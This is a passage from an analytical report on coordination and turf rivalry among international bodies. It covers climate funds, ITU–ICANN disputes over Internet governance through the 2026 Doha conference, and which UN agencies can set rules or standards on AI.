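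On 4 December 2023 the GEF, the Adaptation Fund, the CIF and the GCF issued a joint declaration in Dubai, promising to improve access, help countries build capacity, plan programmes together, develop common indicators and harmonise their procedures. The funds drafted an action plan in 2024 but never formally adopted it. The GCF told Gallagher and colleagues that updating the plan would have been too much administrative work and that joint working groups were carrying out its tasks. Outsiders can no longer easily tell which tasks are under way and which the funds have dropped.

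Coordination has produced its clearest results in communications and data. The funds now have a shared website for finding project documents, and in 2025 they published their first joint report on results. These steps provide some of the common reporting that Lee and colleagues found missing, although the funds still count the people they help in different ways.

Access has changed less, and some of the improvements are older than the declaration. Since 2014 the GCF has offered a faster route to accreditation for bodies that certain other funders have already approved. All 19 of the Adaptation Fund's national bodies had used it by 2023. Accreditation took 45% less time for direct-access bodies that used this route, though some of that difference may be because they had already passed one set of checks. The GCF revised its accreditation rules in 2025, which could open the faster route to more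 bodies.

Other joint work has been slow. In 2021 the Adaptation Fund and the GCF began a scheme to use GCF money to expand successful small projects, but they did not finish its procedures until July 2025. The GEF and the GCF are trying out joint programmes, but an official from one participating country said each project still needed approval from both boards and would probably need separate reports.

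Officials from poor and island states told Gallagher and colleagues that they had seen little practical benefit, and several regarded the effort as mainly publicity. The researchers interviewed only a few people and did not set out to evaluate the funds. Still, the pattern fits the expectation that agencies share visible, inexpensive work more readily than control over their own procedures. One interviewee suggested that the funds compete and want results they can claim as their own.

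### Does variety help recipients?

There is a good case for keeping several funds. *Future of the Funds*, a World Resources Institute comparison of seven funds drawing on interviews with more than 50 people, argued that "some duplication is beneficial because it provides choice". A country can go to the Adaptation Fund for a small grant and to the CIF for a large loan. A national body can gain experience with the Adaptation Fund before applying to the GCF. In Rwanda, the CIF's forest investments are building on earlier work that the GEF paid for, according to the Climate Policy Initiative's *Raising the Bar*.

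Having several funds can also protect countries when one runs low. In 2022 the GCF was short of money it could commit and approved projects worth only $1.42 billion, half its 2021 total. Countries with access to another fund could apply there instead. But this protection is limited because the funds share most of their donors, and a government that turns against climate aid can cut its contributions to all of them at once.

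Many of the poorest countries have little real choice between funds, because direct access to two funds is of little use to a country that has not obtained a project from either. Recipients benefit when funds offer different kinds of support, such as small grants, help with preparing projects or large loans. Differences in forms and reporting schedules do not help them, and the funds could reduce these without merging.

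One way to do this is mutual recognition, in which each fund automatically accepts the others' accreditation. The loss and damage fund chose a weaker version and will judge case by case whether another fund's standards achieve the same result as its own. The GCF's civil society observers warned in 2025 that harmonisation could weaken the GCF's protections for Indigenous peoples by letting in development banks with less thorough standards. Some of the differences between the funds are deliberate, and removing them would make applying easier but leave people living near the projects less protected.

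WRI recommended that the funds first specialise, and that governments then close or merge some of them within four to eight years. It thought the GCF might eventually take over the CIF's work, but warned that the GCF was not yet ready. Governments have instead kept all seven funds and added an eighth. The GEF was drafting plans to 2030 for its Special Climate Change Fund, which WRI had expected to become dormant without new contributions. From 2019 to 2021, that fund's administrative costs equalled more than half the money it committed to projects.

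Merging the funds would not solve the shortage of money, which depends on what governments are willing to pay. In November 2024 states agreed to raise annual payments from the UN climate convention's funds to at least three times their 2022 level by 2030. In early 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, more than the administrative costs of all twelve World Bank-held funds over thirteen years, and in January 2026 it gave up its seat on the fund's board.

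## How did agencies fight over who governs the Internet?

Governments created the climate funds, but engineers and companies had built the main institutions of the Internet before most governments took an interest. When Internet governance reached the UN, the ITU had to compete with organisations outside the UN as well as other UN agencies.

### Names, addresses and standards

The Internet needs an address for every computer, names that lead people to those addresses, and technical rules that all equipment follows. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit in California that coordinates domain names and the global pool of addresses. Five regional registries hand out blocks of addresses to network operators. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the core standards, which are voluntary, and anyone can join its discussions.

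The ITU had a reasonable claim to all of this work. Its constitution defines telecommunication as any transmission of signs, writing, images or sounds by wire, radio or optical systems, which covers Internet traffic. For decades it had also standardised international telephone numbers and allocated radio frequencies. In the 1980s its standards committee helped promote a rival set of networking rules, but most network operators chose the Internet's rules, which were already working.

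In 1997 the ITU backed a plan to manage domain names from Geneva. The US government, which had paid for much of the early network, objected, and a year later ICANN began work under agreements with the US Commerce Department. Many developing countries asked why one government should supervise a resource that everyone used. ICANN's defenders answered that an intergovernmental body would be slow and would give governments that censor their own citizens a say over the Internet in other countries.

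### A summit and a forum without power

The idea of a world summit on digital technology came out of the ITU's 1998 conference in Minneapolis, the first milestone on the timeline in ITU's *Final Briefing of the Open Consultation Process* (2026). The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed on a plan for spreading digital technology but deadlocked over the Internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group.

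The 40 members of the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance, drawn from governments, companies and civil society, agreed on a definition of Internet governance but not on who should oversee it. They proposed four models, including one that would have transferred US oversight of ICANN to a council of governments and another that would have created no new oversight body. By late 2005 even the European Union wanted a larger role for governments. The United States refused, and without an agreement it would keep its existing role. The need for consensus protected the Climate Investment Funds in much the same way.

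In Tunis, governments created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to everyone that would have no oversight function and would not replace any existing body. They also promised "enhanced cooperation", through which governments could make international Internet policy on an equal footing while leaving day-to-day technical work alone. They did not say where this would happen. ICANN's critics expected a new intergovernmental process, while ICANN's defenders thought existing bodies could handle enhanced cooperation. Two working groups later tried to settle the question, but neither could agree on recommendations.

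The Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has inspired more than 170 national, regional and youth forums. It lets officials, engineers and campaigners argue with one another, which few UN meetings do, but it cannot settle disputes or instruct anyone. The United States probably would not have accepted a forum with those powers.

### The Dubai conference of 2012

The next attempt was to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that dealt mainly with how telephone companies connected international calls and paid one another. When the ITU's members met in Dubai in December 2012 to update it, Russia and several Arab states wanted governments to have authority over Internet names and addresses. European telephone companies had suggested that whoever sends Internet traffic should pay for its delivery. The United States and most European governments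 wanted to keep the Internet out of the treaty.

The proposals on names, addresses and payment all failed. The conference split over milder texts.

| Text | What it provided | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Member states have a right of access to international telecommunication services | Human rights belong to people, and states under sanctions could use the clause |
| Article 5A | States shall endeavour to ensure the security and robustness of networks | It could justify surveillance and bring cybersecurity into the ITU's treaty |
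| Article 5B | States should endeavour to limit unsolicited bulk electronic communications (spam) | Recognising spam can mean inspecting the content of messages |
| Resolution 3 (not binding) | Governments should have an equal role in international Internet governance | It gave the ITU a foothold in a subject that others already handled |

Delegates voted 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, to adopt the preamble's access clause. They did not vote on the treaty as a whole, so the split is usually measured by who signed it. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed at the conference and 55 did not. Brazil, China, Russia and most African and Arab states signed. The United States, Japan and the members of the European Union did not. Neither did India, Kenya or Costa Rica, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries.

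The treaty never mentioned ICANN, and its first article excluded the content of communications from its scope. Its opponents worried more about precedent, because they thought a treaty that mentioned spam and security would give the ITU a mandate to return to both at every later conference. Supporters found this objection hard to accept, because many of them had slow, expensive connections clogged by spam, which they saw as an ordinary problem for a telecommunications agency.

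The new regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that had accepted them, while the others remained under the 1988 text. By then the United States had announced that it would give up its supervision of ICANN, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took over. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made the country's special role harder to defend, and the threat of another dispute like the one in Dubai probably did too. ICANN's community of companies, engineers, users and governments took over the supervision in October 2016.

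### Sharing out the summit's follow-up

The UN bodies had less trouble dividing the summit's development work. The 2003 plan set out eleven "action lines" and assigned one or more UN bodies to lead or "facilitate" each. Agency officials described the current division to governments in November 2025 (UN DESA, *WSIS+20 UN Agencies Briefing*, 2025). The ITU leads on infrastructure, capacity building, security and the legal and policy environment. UNESCO facilitates in six areas, including e-learning, media and ethics. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) shares e-business with the International Trade Centre and the Universal Postal Union. UNDP named three lines, two of which the ITU also listed: capacity building and the policy environment.

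The agencies coordinate through the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), which has a rotating chair and a secretariat at the ITU. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a body of 43 states that UNCTAD services, reviews the agencies' progress for ECOSOC. UNGIS is designed much like UN-Water, except that one member permanently runs the secretariat and the group's work goes to a formal intergovernmental body. Schubert and Gupta thought links to formal decisions would help a coordination mechanism.

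Most of the achievements the ITU listed at the briefing were visible ones. The summit's annual forum in Geneva has drawn over 50,000 participants, a database holds more than 19,000 digital projects, and a yearly contest honours 18 winners and 72 "champions". These figures measure attendance and listings, so they are little evidence that anyone got a better connection. The joint training is more substantial, though small. The ITU and UNESCO jointly trained policymakers from 30 countries, and a UNDP project with the ITU trained 300 professionals from more than 60.

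### Why the Compact reopened the question

In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital subjects including connectivity, human rights online, data and AI. Diplomats negotiated it in New York, whereas the summit's follow-up was based in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres had earlier suggested a new digital cooperation forum, but many supporters of the Internet Governance Forum saw it as a rival, and states dropped the idea. In December 2024 the Assembly approved a new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to follow up the Compact. It opened in New York in January 2025 under Amandeep Singh Gill, who had been the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

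The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, described the resulting contest shortly before the forum's June 2025 meeting in Norway. It wrote that agencies in Geneva and Paris feared losing "control" of digital matters to New York, and that the new office saw the summit process as competition but never said so openly. The project attributed these claims to unnamed UN observers, so they are better evidence of what insiders believed than of what the office intended.

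Even so, the fear had a basis in how the UN works, because Guterres could direct the new office but not the ITU or UNESCO. If governments came to treat the Compact as the main framework and the summit's action lines as superseded, money and attention would move towards officials who answered to him. The labels "New York" and "Geneva" simplify the matter, because UNDP and the department that hosts the Internet Governance Forum's secretariat are based in New York and have roles in the summit process.

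The threat seems to have improved cooperation among the older bodies. According to the Internet Governance Project, the ITU, UNESCO and the science and technology commission worked together and lobbied governments to insist on combining the two processes. The turf-war model of Herrera and colleagues has only two players, so it cannot show how a third agency gives two rivals a reason to share. Governments did not want to deal with two processes either. They still had to decide whether to carry out the Compact through the summit's machinery or absorb that machinery into the Compact.

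CADE's *The United Nations Group on the Information Society highlights its system-wide coordination* reported that UNGIS had asked for explicit recognition in the summit's twenty-year review. ECOSOC strongly supported it in 2025. According to CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation*, the council recommended that the lead agencies work the Compact's commitments into their action lines and that UNGIS admit more UN offices.

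### The twenty-year review

The General Assembly finished the review on 17 December 2025 by adopting resolution 80/173 by consensus. The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, includes language that both camps wanted. States agreed that Internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", as ICANN's defenders had sought. In the same paragraph, they reaffirmed the promises made in Tunis, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", as its critics had sought, but after twenty years they had still not said what enhanced cooperation required.

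States made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, where before it had depended on renewable mandates and voluntary donations. The states called for "appropriate staffing and resources" but left the money to the UN's normal budget procedures and asked the Secretary-General for a funding proposal. The Secretariat is cutting a fifth of its posts, so the forum may still be understaffed.

Some governments also wanted the forum to include a segment for governments. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that members of the G77, the main group of developing countries, thought governments and companies in the global North were increasingly shaping decisions that affected them. Others feared that such a segment would erode the principle that everyone takes part together. The compromise was a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". CADE's *UN member states adopt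 WSIS+20 outcome document* noted that the forum already has separate tracks for groups such as parliamentarians. This seems to weaken the objection, although parliamentarians, unlike governments, do not negotiate treaties. The forum's first meeting since the review is due in Nairobi in mid-December 2026.

The Assembly recognised both sides in the contest between New York and Geneva. It called UNGIS "the United Nations system inter-agency mechanism" for coherence and coordination on digital matters, and noted that the New York office exists "to facilitate United Nations system-wide coordination on digital cooperation". The wording on UNGIS is stronger, since states called for the group to continue and grow but only noted the office. They gave neither body authority over the other. A separate Working Group on Digital Technologies, which the New York office and the ITU co-chair, follows up the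 Compact. The UN therefore has two interagency groups for overlapping sets of commitments, and the ITU helps to run both.

States asked UNGIS for a joint road map to connect the two processes, "within existing mandates and resources". The group presented a draft to the commission in April 2026. Switzerland, Britain, Austria and the EU called it a useful start but wanted it to be more practical, according to statements published by UNGIS (2026). Britain and Switzerland asked for detailed timelines and measurable outcomes, and the EU wanted the overlaps and gaps in each action line identified. Portugal objected that the draft went beyond the agreed language and gave parts of the summit process a more central role than states had accepted. The New York office offered full support, then suggested adding venues from outside the summit process, such as the UN's science, technology and innovation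 forum.

Agencies had come to compete for standing in a document meant to settle who does what. So far, the Internet Governance Project seems to have been about right in forecasting that the two processes would continue side by side with little integration. The next test of that forecast is in 2027, when the lead agencies must present road maps for their action lines and the Assembly reviews the Compact. The summit process will continue until at least 2035, when the Assembly will review it again.

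### Doha, November 2026

The ITU's members took up its role again at their four-yearly conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The agency now calls itself the UN specialized agency for digital technologies, a broader description than the telecommunications purposes in its constitution. It already works on Internet-based networks, domain names, IPv6 addresses and online services under five standing resolutions, on which ITU (2026) reported to its council in March. The council's working group on Internet policy, which only governments can join, had discussed the twenty-year review within weeks of its adoption, according to *23rd Meeting of ITU Council Working Group on International Internet-related Public Policy* (2026) by the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities mostly from former Soviet states.

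The best guide to what ICANN's defenders feared is the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The society is a non-profit that supports the IETF and owns the organisation that runs the .org domain, so it has a direct interest in the outcome. It opposed:

- a new conference to renegotiate the telecommunication regulations, which could repeat the split of 2012
- ITU control over routing and addressing
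- government-mandated charges for sending traffic
- a larger role for the council's working group
- making cybersecurity a thematic priority in the ITU's strategic plan

Governments had submitted proposals on several of these subjects. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that two days before the opening, a group of African countries filed an amendment to Resolution 146, which governs how the ITU reviews the regulations. In January, at the final meeting of the ITU's expert group on the regulations, contributors from Belarus, Tajikistan and two Russian telecommunications companies had proposed next steps for revising them (RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026)). Other governments wanted to end the reviews. China proposed changes on multilingual domain names, and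 Asia-Pacific and Arab states filed separate amendments on IPv6, according to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November*.

Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the Doha conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, or 88% of those present. In Dubai, 62% of the delegations entitled to sign did so. The two figures are not directly comparable because Dubai produced a telecommunications treaty, while a conference like Doha's mostly adopts plans, budgets and resolutions, which governments have less reason to reject as a package.

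The outcome on Internet governance was still not public in early December. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* found no explanation in the ITU's closing announcement of how members had resolved the contested proposals, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the list of priorities, which has items on submarine cables, lunar radio spectrum, child safety and AI standards but none on Internet governance. The omission could mean that a stalemate left the old resolutions roughly as they were, or that the ITU preferred not to advertise changes. The secrecy slightly supports the ITU's critics, because anyone can read an IETF standard on the day it appears.

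### Did rivalry protect the Internet or neglect its users?

Rivalry may have kept the Internet open by preventing any single authority from controlling it. No organisation has gained power over names, addresses, standards and content together, and the refusals in Dubai are the clearest case of states blocking a move towards such control.

This overstates the role of rivalry, because the technical jobs at the centre of the network were never spread among rivals. ICANN alone coordinates the top level of the domain name system, funded by domain registration fees, and each regional registry serves its own territory. The work gets done because each task has one owner with an income, which is the recommended solution to the volunteer's dilemma. Opposition from powerful states and the existence of a working system kept the ITU out.

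The system also hasn't kept the Internet open for everyone. China built its national filtering system without an ITU treaty, and many governments shut down access during protests and elections. Giving the ITU authority over the Internet might have made such controls more respectable, or it might have changed little, since the ITU has standardised telephone numbers for decades without regulating what people say on the phone.

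Rivalry probably mattered more as a source of pressure on ICANN. Governments were threatening to move its work to the ITU, which gave it a strong reason to answer their complaints. ICANN expanded the role of its governmental advisory committee, introduced domain names in Arabic, Chinese and other scripts from 2010, and accepted new checks on its board when American supervision ended. Landau's argument that overlap allows comparison applies here, even though the ITU never ran a competing system.

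Many organizations work on online insecurity and abuse, although the opposite reading of the contest is that it left no one responsible for these problems. The ITU leads the summit's action line on security and helps countries set up teams to respond to cyberattacks. The UN's disarmament office has supported years of talks on how states should behave in cyberspace, and governments have now agreed on a permanent mechanism for them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime serves a cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Outside the UN, ICANN has required companies that sell domain names to act against those used for phishing and malicious software since 2024.

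None of these bodies can investigate a major cyberattack and declare which government was behind it. Settling the dispute between the ITU and ICANN would not fill this gap in mandates. Several of the most capable governments carry out such attacks themselves, and others tolerate criminals who target foreigners. These governments have kept the power to name culprits for themselves, which lets them choose when to use it.

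If the absence of ITU rules had caused the spam problem, states that accepted Article 5B of the 2012 treaty should have reduced spam more than states that refused it. There is no good evidence that they did. This is a weak test, because the accepting governments agreed only to "endeavour" to act, and mail providers' filters removed most spam in both groups.

The division of mandates matters more for help to poorer countries. A government with few specialists needs someone to train its response team and pay for equipment, and the ITU is entitled to do both. The Internet Society accepts that work as long as it stays within technical assistance, but it opposed giving cybersecurity higher priority in the ITU's plans. Its concern about a wider mandate is understandable after Dubai. But if that concern keeps the ITU's security work small and no other body pays for the training, the countries with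 the weakest defences are harmed by a dispute over domain names and treaties.

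## What may each UN body do about AI?

The contest over the Internet was mostly between the ITU and organisations outside the UN, but many more UN bodies can claim a role in AI. What each body may do depends on the powers in its founding treaty and on which of those powers its members have chosen to use. Several bodies can make binding rules, but on AI their members have mostly preferred advice and voluntary standards.

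A body's reach also depends on which stage of an AI system's life its rules cover. A company trains a model on data, tests it and releases it. Other organisations then use the model, often inside their own products, and its use affects workers, patients or whole societies. A rule about hiring software, for example, applies at the use stage and need not affect how the model inside it is trained.

### The UN's inventory of its own rules

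The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) has the fullest list of relevant instruments. An interagency group led by the ITU and UNESCO surveyed 57 UN bodies, received 45 replies and interviewed ten of the bodies. Respondents named more than 50 laws and other instruments that apply to AI or could be made to.

The annex has about 70 entries, from human rights treaties to a police toolkit and a website on children's data. About 25 are marked as legally binding and about 20 as being about AI itself, but none is marked as both. The binding ones are general agreements on matters such as discrimination, copyright and aircraft safety, and most bind only the states that have ratified them.

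The ticks are a rough guide to the law. One is next to the Sendai Framework, a voluntary 2015 agreement between states on disaster risk, and the compilers said they had not tried to classify the instruments legally. But the agencies nominated their own instruments, and each had reason to include anything that made its role look larger. If a binding UN instrument on AI had existed in 2024, one of them would almost certainly have named it.

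Voluntary instruments can influence what governments do. Scotland built UNICEF's guidance on AI for children into its AI strategy, and INTERPOL and 15 law enforcement agencies tried out a toolkit from UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute. But according to the white paper, private companies drive most AI development, and enforcement of UN instruments depends on whether governments are able and willing to regulate.

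Most respondents to the survey named biased data, discrimination and the widening digital divide among the top three risks the UN should address, and nearly all wanted to prioritize building the skills of public administrations. These answers fit what most UN agencies already do, which is help governments use technologies and deal with their effects.

### UNESCO and ethics

UNESCO's constitution covers education, science and culture, and its members have long treated the ethics of science as part of that. Its General Conference can adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority, and these bind the states that ratify them. It can also adopt recommendations by a simple majority. These are not binding, but members must submit them to their national authorities and report on what they have done.

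UNESCO's members chose to address AI through a recommendation, adopting the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 193 states support it. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

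The Recommendation covers the whole life of an AI system, from research and design through use to disassembly. It calls for human oversight, transparency and accountability, and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. No other UN text on AI is as broad, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless its own government has written the same rules into law.

UNESCO puts the Recommendation into practice mainly through readiness assessments of countries rather than AI systems. The government sets up a steering committee of ministers, companies, academics and civil society groups. The committee looks for gaps in the country's laws, economy, education, research, infrastructure, and social and cultural conditions. UNESCO publishes the results online and can then help with reforms, but a published assessment doesn't show that the government has filled the gaps. In 2024 UNESCO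 was piloting the method in a first group of 50 countries.

UNESCO also offers an ethical impact assessment for public bodies considering buying a particular AI system. This is closer to testing, but it too is voluntary, and it usually happens after the developer has finished the underlying model.

Two other UN bodies, UNDP and the ITU, also assess AI readiness. UNDP's assessment builds on UNESCO's Recommendation and focuses on government as a promoter and user of technology. By 2024 UNDP had carried it out in three countries and planned to extend it to 35. The ITU's framework rates how well a country or sector can integrate AI. The three assessments have different emphases, so they overlap without necessarily duplicating one another, but a small ministry could have to answer similar questions three times.

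UNESCO's regular budget for 2024–25 was about $685 million, which covered school programmes and heritage sites as well as AI. Donors including Japan and the European Union have helped fund the country assessments. When the United States leaves, the agency will lose roughly 8% of its total income.

### The ITU's mandate, staff and money

The ITU's mandate is for telecommunications, and its members first applied it expressly to AI in 2022. The ITU's *Resolution 214* recognises that AI in this field brings opportunities and challenges. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* quotes the members' decision that the ITU should continue work on AI related to telecommunications and information technology "within its mandate and core competencies". That limit can be read broadly, because nearly every AI system runs on information technology. The ITU's standards and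 development conferences added AI resolutions in 2024 and 2025.

The ITU works mainly through technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. Engineers from governments and companies write them in study groups. The standards are voluntary unless a government puts one into law or a buyer writes one into a contract. Both happen often enough that a standard can shape a market.

The agency also administers two binding treaties, one on radio frequencies and one containing the telecommunication regulations that split its members in 2012. In *Call for AI red lines*, Hill (2025) urged the expert group reviewing those regulations to support binding provisions on AI in international telecommunications services. This looks an unlikely route to AI rules, because there is little agreement on reopening the regulations for any purpose.

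ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists more than 470 AI standards and related publications that the agency had published or was preparing by March 2026. Two years earlier, the UN white paper reported over 100 published standards and 120 in preparation, but it left out related publications, so the two totals can't be used to calculate growth. Much of the work addresses narrow engineering problems such as running mobile networks, compressing images, predicting speech quality and monitoring the radio spectrum. A smaller part covers the security of AI agents, programs that pursue goals and take actions on a user's behalf.

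An internal ITU review in 2025 found over 100 AI activities and more than 40 staff working on them as "active AI curators", a phrase that doesn't specify how much of their time they spend on AI. ITU members choose how many units of dues to pay, and ITU (2022) kept the value of a unit at 318,000 Swiss francs for 2024 to 2027. With dues fixed, growth has to come from savings, surpluses or donors. In 2026 the secretariat asked the ITU's council for extra money for AI and referred it to an ITU budget paper that proposed uses for 10.24 million francs left over from 2025.

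Sponsors help pay for AI for Good, the ITU's annual summit. ITU (2026) lists 2025 contributions as small as 20,000 francs, from Innovate Australia. The combined summit and digital development forum drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries in July 2026, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). A new commission met there under President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, whose company, Salesforce, sells AI agents. The secretariat told its council that the summit programme created "viral moments" that raised the ITU's visibility, the kind of reward agencies would pursue under the turf-war model.

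### Benchmarks for foundation models

A few ITU standards apply to foundation models, the large general models on which many other products depend. *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (F.748.44, 2025) sets out the abilities, test data, method and software that a benchmark, or standard test, should cover. Testers examine a model's understanding, content generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and can score its answers automatically or by hand.

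A study group consented to the standard on 24 January 2025, and final approval came 51 days later, on 16 March, according to ITU. ITU's fast procedure for technical texts allows a standard to pass after a comment period without a vote of all member states. Few UN bodies can agree on a text about a new technology in under two months.

A broader framework, F.748.77, followed in December 2025. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes its steps in order: assessors decide what they need to know, prepare the data and equipment, run the tests, analyse the results and possibly publish them. They judge functionality, accuracy, reliability, interactivity, suitability for real uses and security, which includes how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* lists other standards in the series, which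 cover models that handle images or forecasts. One is for measuring how soon a model begins its reply and how much text it produces each second.

These standards give the ITU a role at the testing stage, which most UN bodies do not have. Their stated purpose is to help companies improve their models and customers compare products. No company has to run the tests, show anyone the results or hold back a model that does badly. The ITU's contents list for the 2025 benchmark has headings for reliability and robustness, but none for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a weapon.

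### Robots and AI agents

The ITU also sets up focus groups, which bring in outside experts to do preparatory work for later standards. According to ITU, its study group on multimedia created a focus group on 19 February 2026 for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a robot or other physical device. The focus group studies how such systems interpret the physical world, learn from trial and error, and work with people. The ITU scheduled the group's second meeting for 11 July in Geneva (ITU, 2026).

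Two days before that meeting, ITU (2026) announced a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. When an agent tries to make a payment, for example, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, whether that person authorised the payment, and whether the agent has begun to behave oddly since it received permission. Existing identity systems suit people and fixed machines but work poorly when one agent passes a task to another.

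The group plans to describe how a service can establish, keep checking and withdraw trust in an agent. Its ITU terms of reference allow it to study what should trigger human intervention, what records an agent should leave and who is accountable for the agent's actions. They exclude "AI governance" and the protocols that agents use. The group can therefore work out how a person might stop an agent, but others would presumably decide when the law should require such a control.

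Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, stresses that a focus group comes before any formal standard. The ITU planned the group's first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027. The ITU's security study group would then have to turn the results into standards, and companies would have to adopt them. Businesses are already using AI agents.

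### What Doha decided about AI

At the ITU's conference in November 2026, members had six proposals for changing Resolution 214, on AI. The proposals came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China with India and Vietnam. Most were modest, according to Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who defended the existing text in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*.

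The sixth came from the United States, which had helped propose the resolution four years earlier. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

Gibson reported that members agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build AI skills. Governance, regulation and ethics do not appear in that priority. This is weak evidence about the American proposal, since the final text was not public in early December and a summary may omit much of it.

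Under a ban, the ITU could probably continue its work on benchmarks and network standards. It would find it harder to justify its course helping officials draw up five-year plans for AI governance, which began in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries. Its part in running the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would also be harder to justify, although the ITU could cite a General Assembly resolution in support of that role.

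### The ILO and algorithmic management

The ILO's conventions carry more legal force than the ITU's technical standards. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference, and each delegate votes individually. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast and binds the countries that ratify it. Those countries must report regularly, and a committee of independent experts examines the reports. Unions and employers' organisations can also bring complaints, so a government's failings can come to light even if other governments are reluctant to raise them.

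None of the ILO conventions in the UN inventory was written for AI, but they apply to what employers do with it. A country may breach its duties under the 1958 convention on discrimination if its law gives women no protection from an employer whose hiring software rejects them. Other conventions cover workplace safety, workers' representatives and employment policy. The ILO's declaration on fundamental rights at work applies to all its members, whether or not they have ratified the underlying conventions. The ILO's guidance on workers' personal data is only advice.

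Much of the ILO's recent work is on algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, sets pay, monitors performance or dismisses workers. Delivery and taxi platforms made the practice familiar, and it has since spread to warehouses and offices. In 2024 the ILO opened an observatory to collect research on AI and digital work. The agency's regular budget for 2024–25, which covered all its work from child labour to pensions, was about $885 million.

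At their June 2025 conference, the ILO's members decided to aim for a binding convention on platform work, with a more detailed recommendation, and left the final negotiation and vote to June 2026. The draft would require platforms to tell workers how they use automated systems, and would let workers request human review of serious decisions such as account suspensions. Under the ILO's usual rules, a convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it and binds only the countries that ratify it.

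Even a widely ratified ILO convention would not cover most of an AI system's life cycle. The ILO's mandate covers employers who use AI and governments that must deal with lost jobs. It also covers one part of development, the work of people who label data and rate models' answers. Labour law can improve their pay and conditions, but it does not determine what the resulting model can do.

### Weapons and international security

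The Security Council can use its binding powers when it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004 it used them in resolution 1540 to require all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. In principle it could also require states to pass laws restricting some dangerous use of AI, or even the training of certain models.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers. The Council first met to discuss AI in July 2023, when members made speeches but imposed no obligations, and it held a high-level debate on the subject in September 2025.

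No state has a veto in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The resolutions it sends to the full Assembly are only recommendations, so votes on them can show how much support a rule would have but cannot create one. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Another, on autonomous weapons, passed by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York the following May.

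Formal talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, take place in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. A group of government experts has met there since 2017 and works by consensus, so any party can block a result. States gave it until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to formulate the elements of a possible instrument. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Even if the group agrees on elements, states would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

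Two older agreements cover more of an AI system's life cycle than any of these talks. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use, so a state must check an AI weapon before deploying it. But each state checks its own weapons and need not publish the result, and the United States has not ratified the protocol. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons by any means, including with AI. It has no inspectors, and its support unit has a staff of about four.

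The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs helps run many of these meetings. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which relies mainly on donations, studies the technology. Neither can test a weapon without a government's permission.

Governments have kept military and civilian AI separate in UN discussions. The General Assembly's scientific panel and its governance dialogue cover only civilian AI, so a model used by both an army and a bank falls under two separate sets of meetings. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (AP, 2026). The panel can assess evidence and participants in the dialogue can discuss it, but neither group can regulate AI.

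### Human rights, health, intellectual property and aviation

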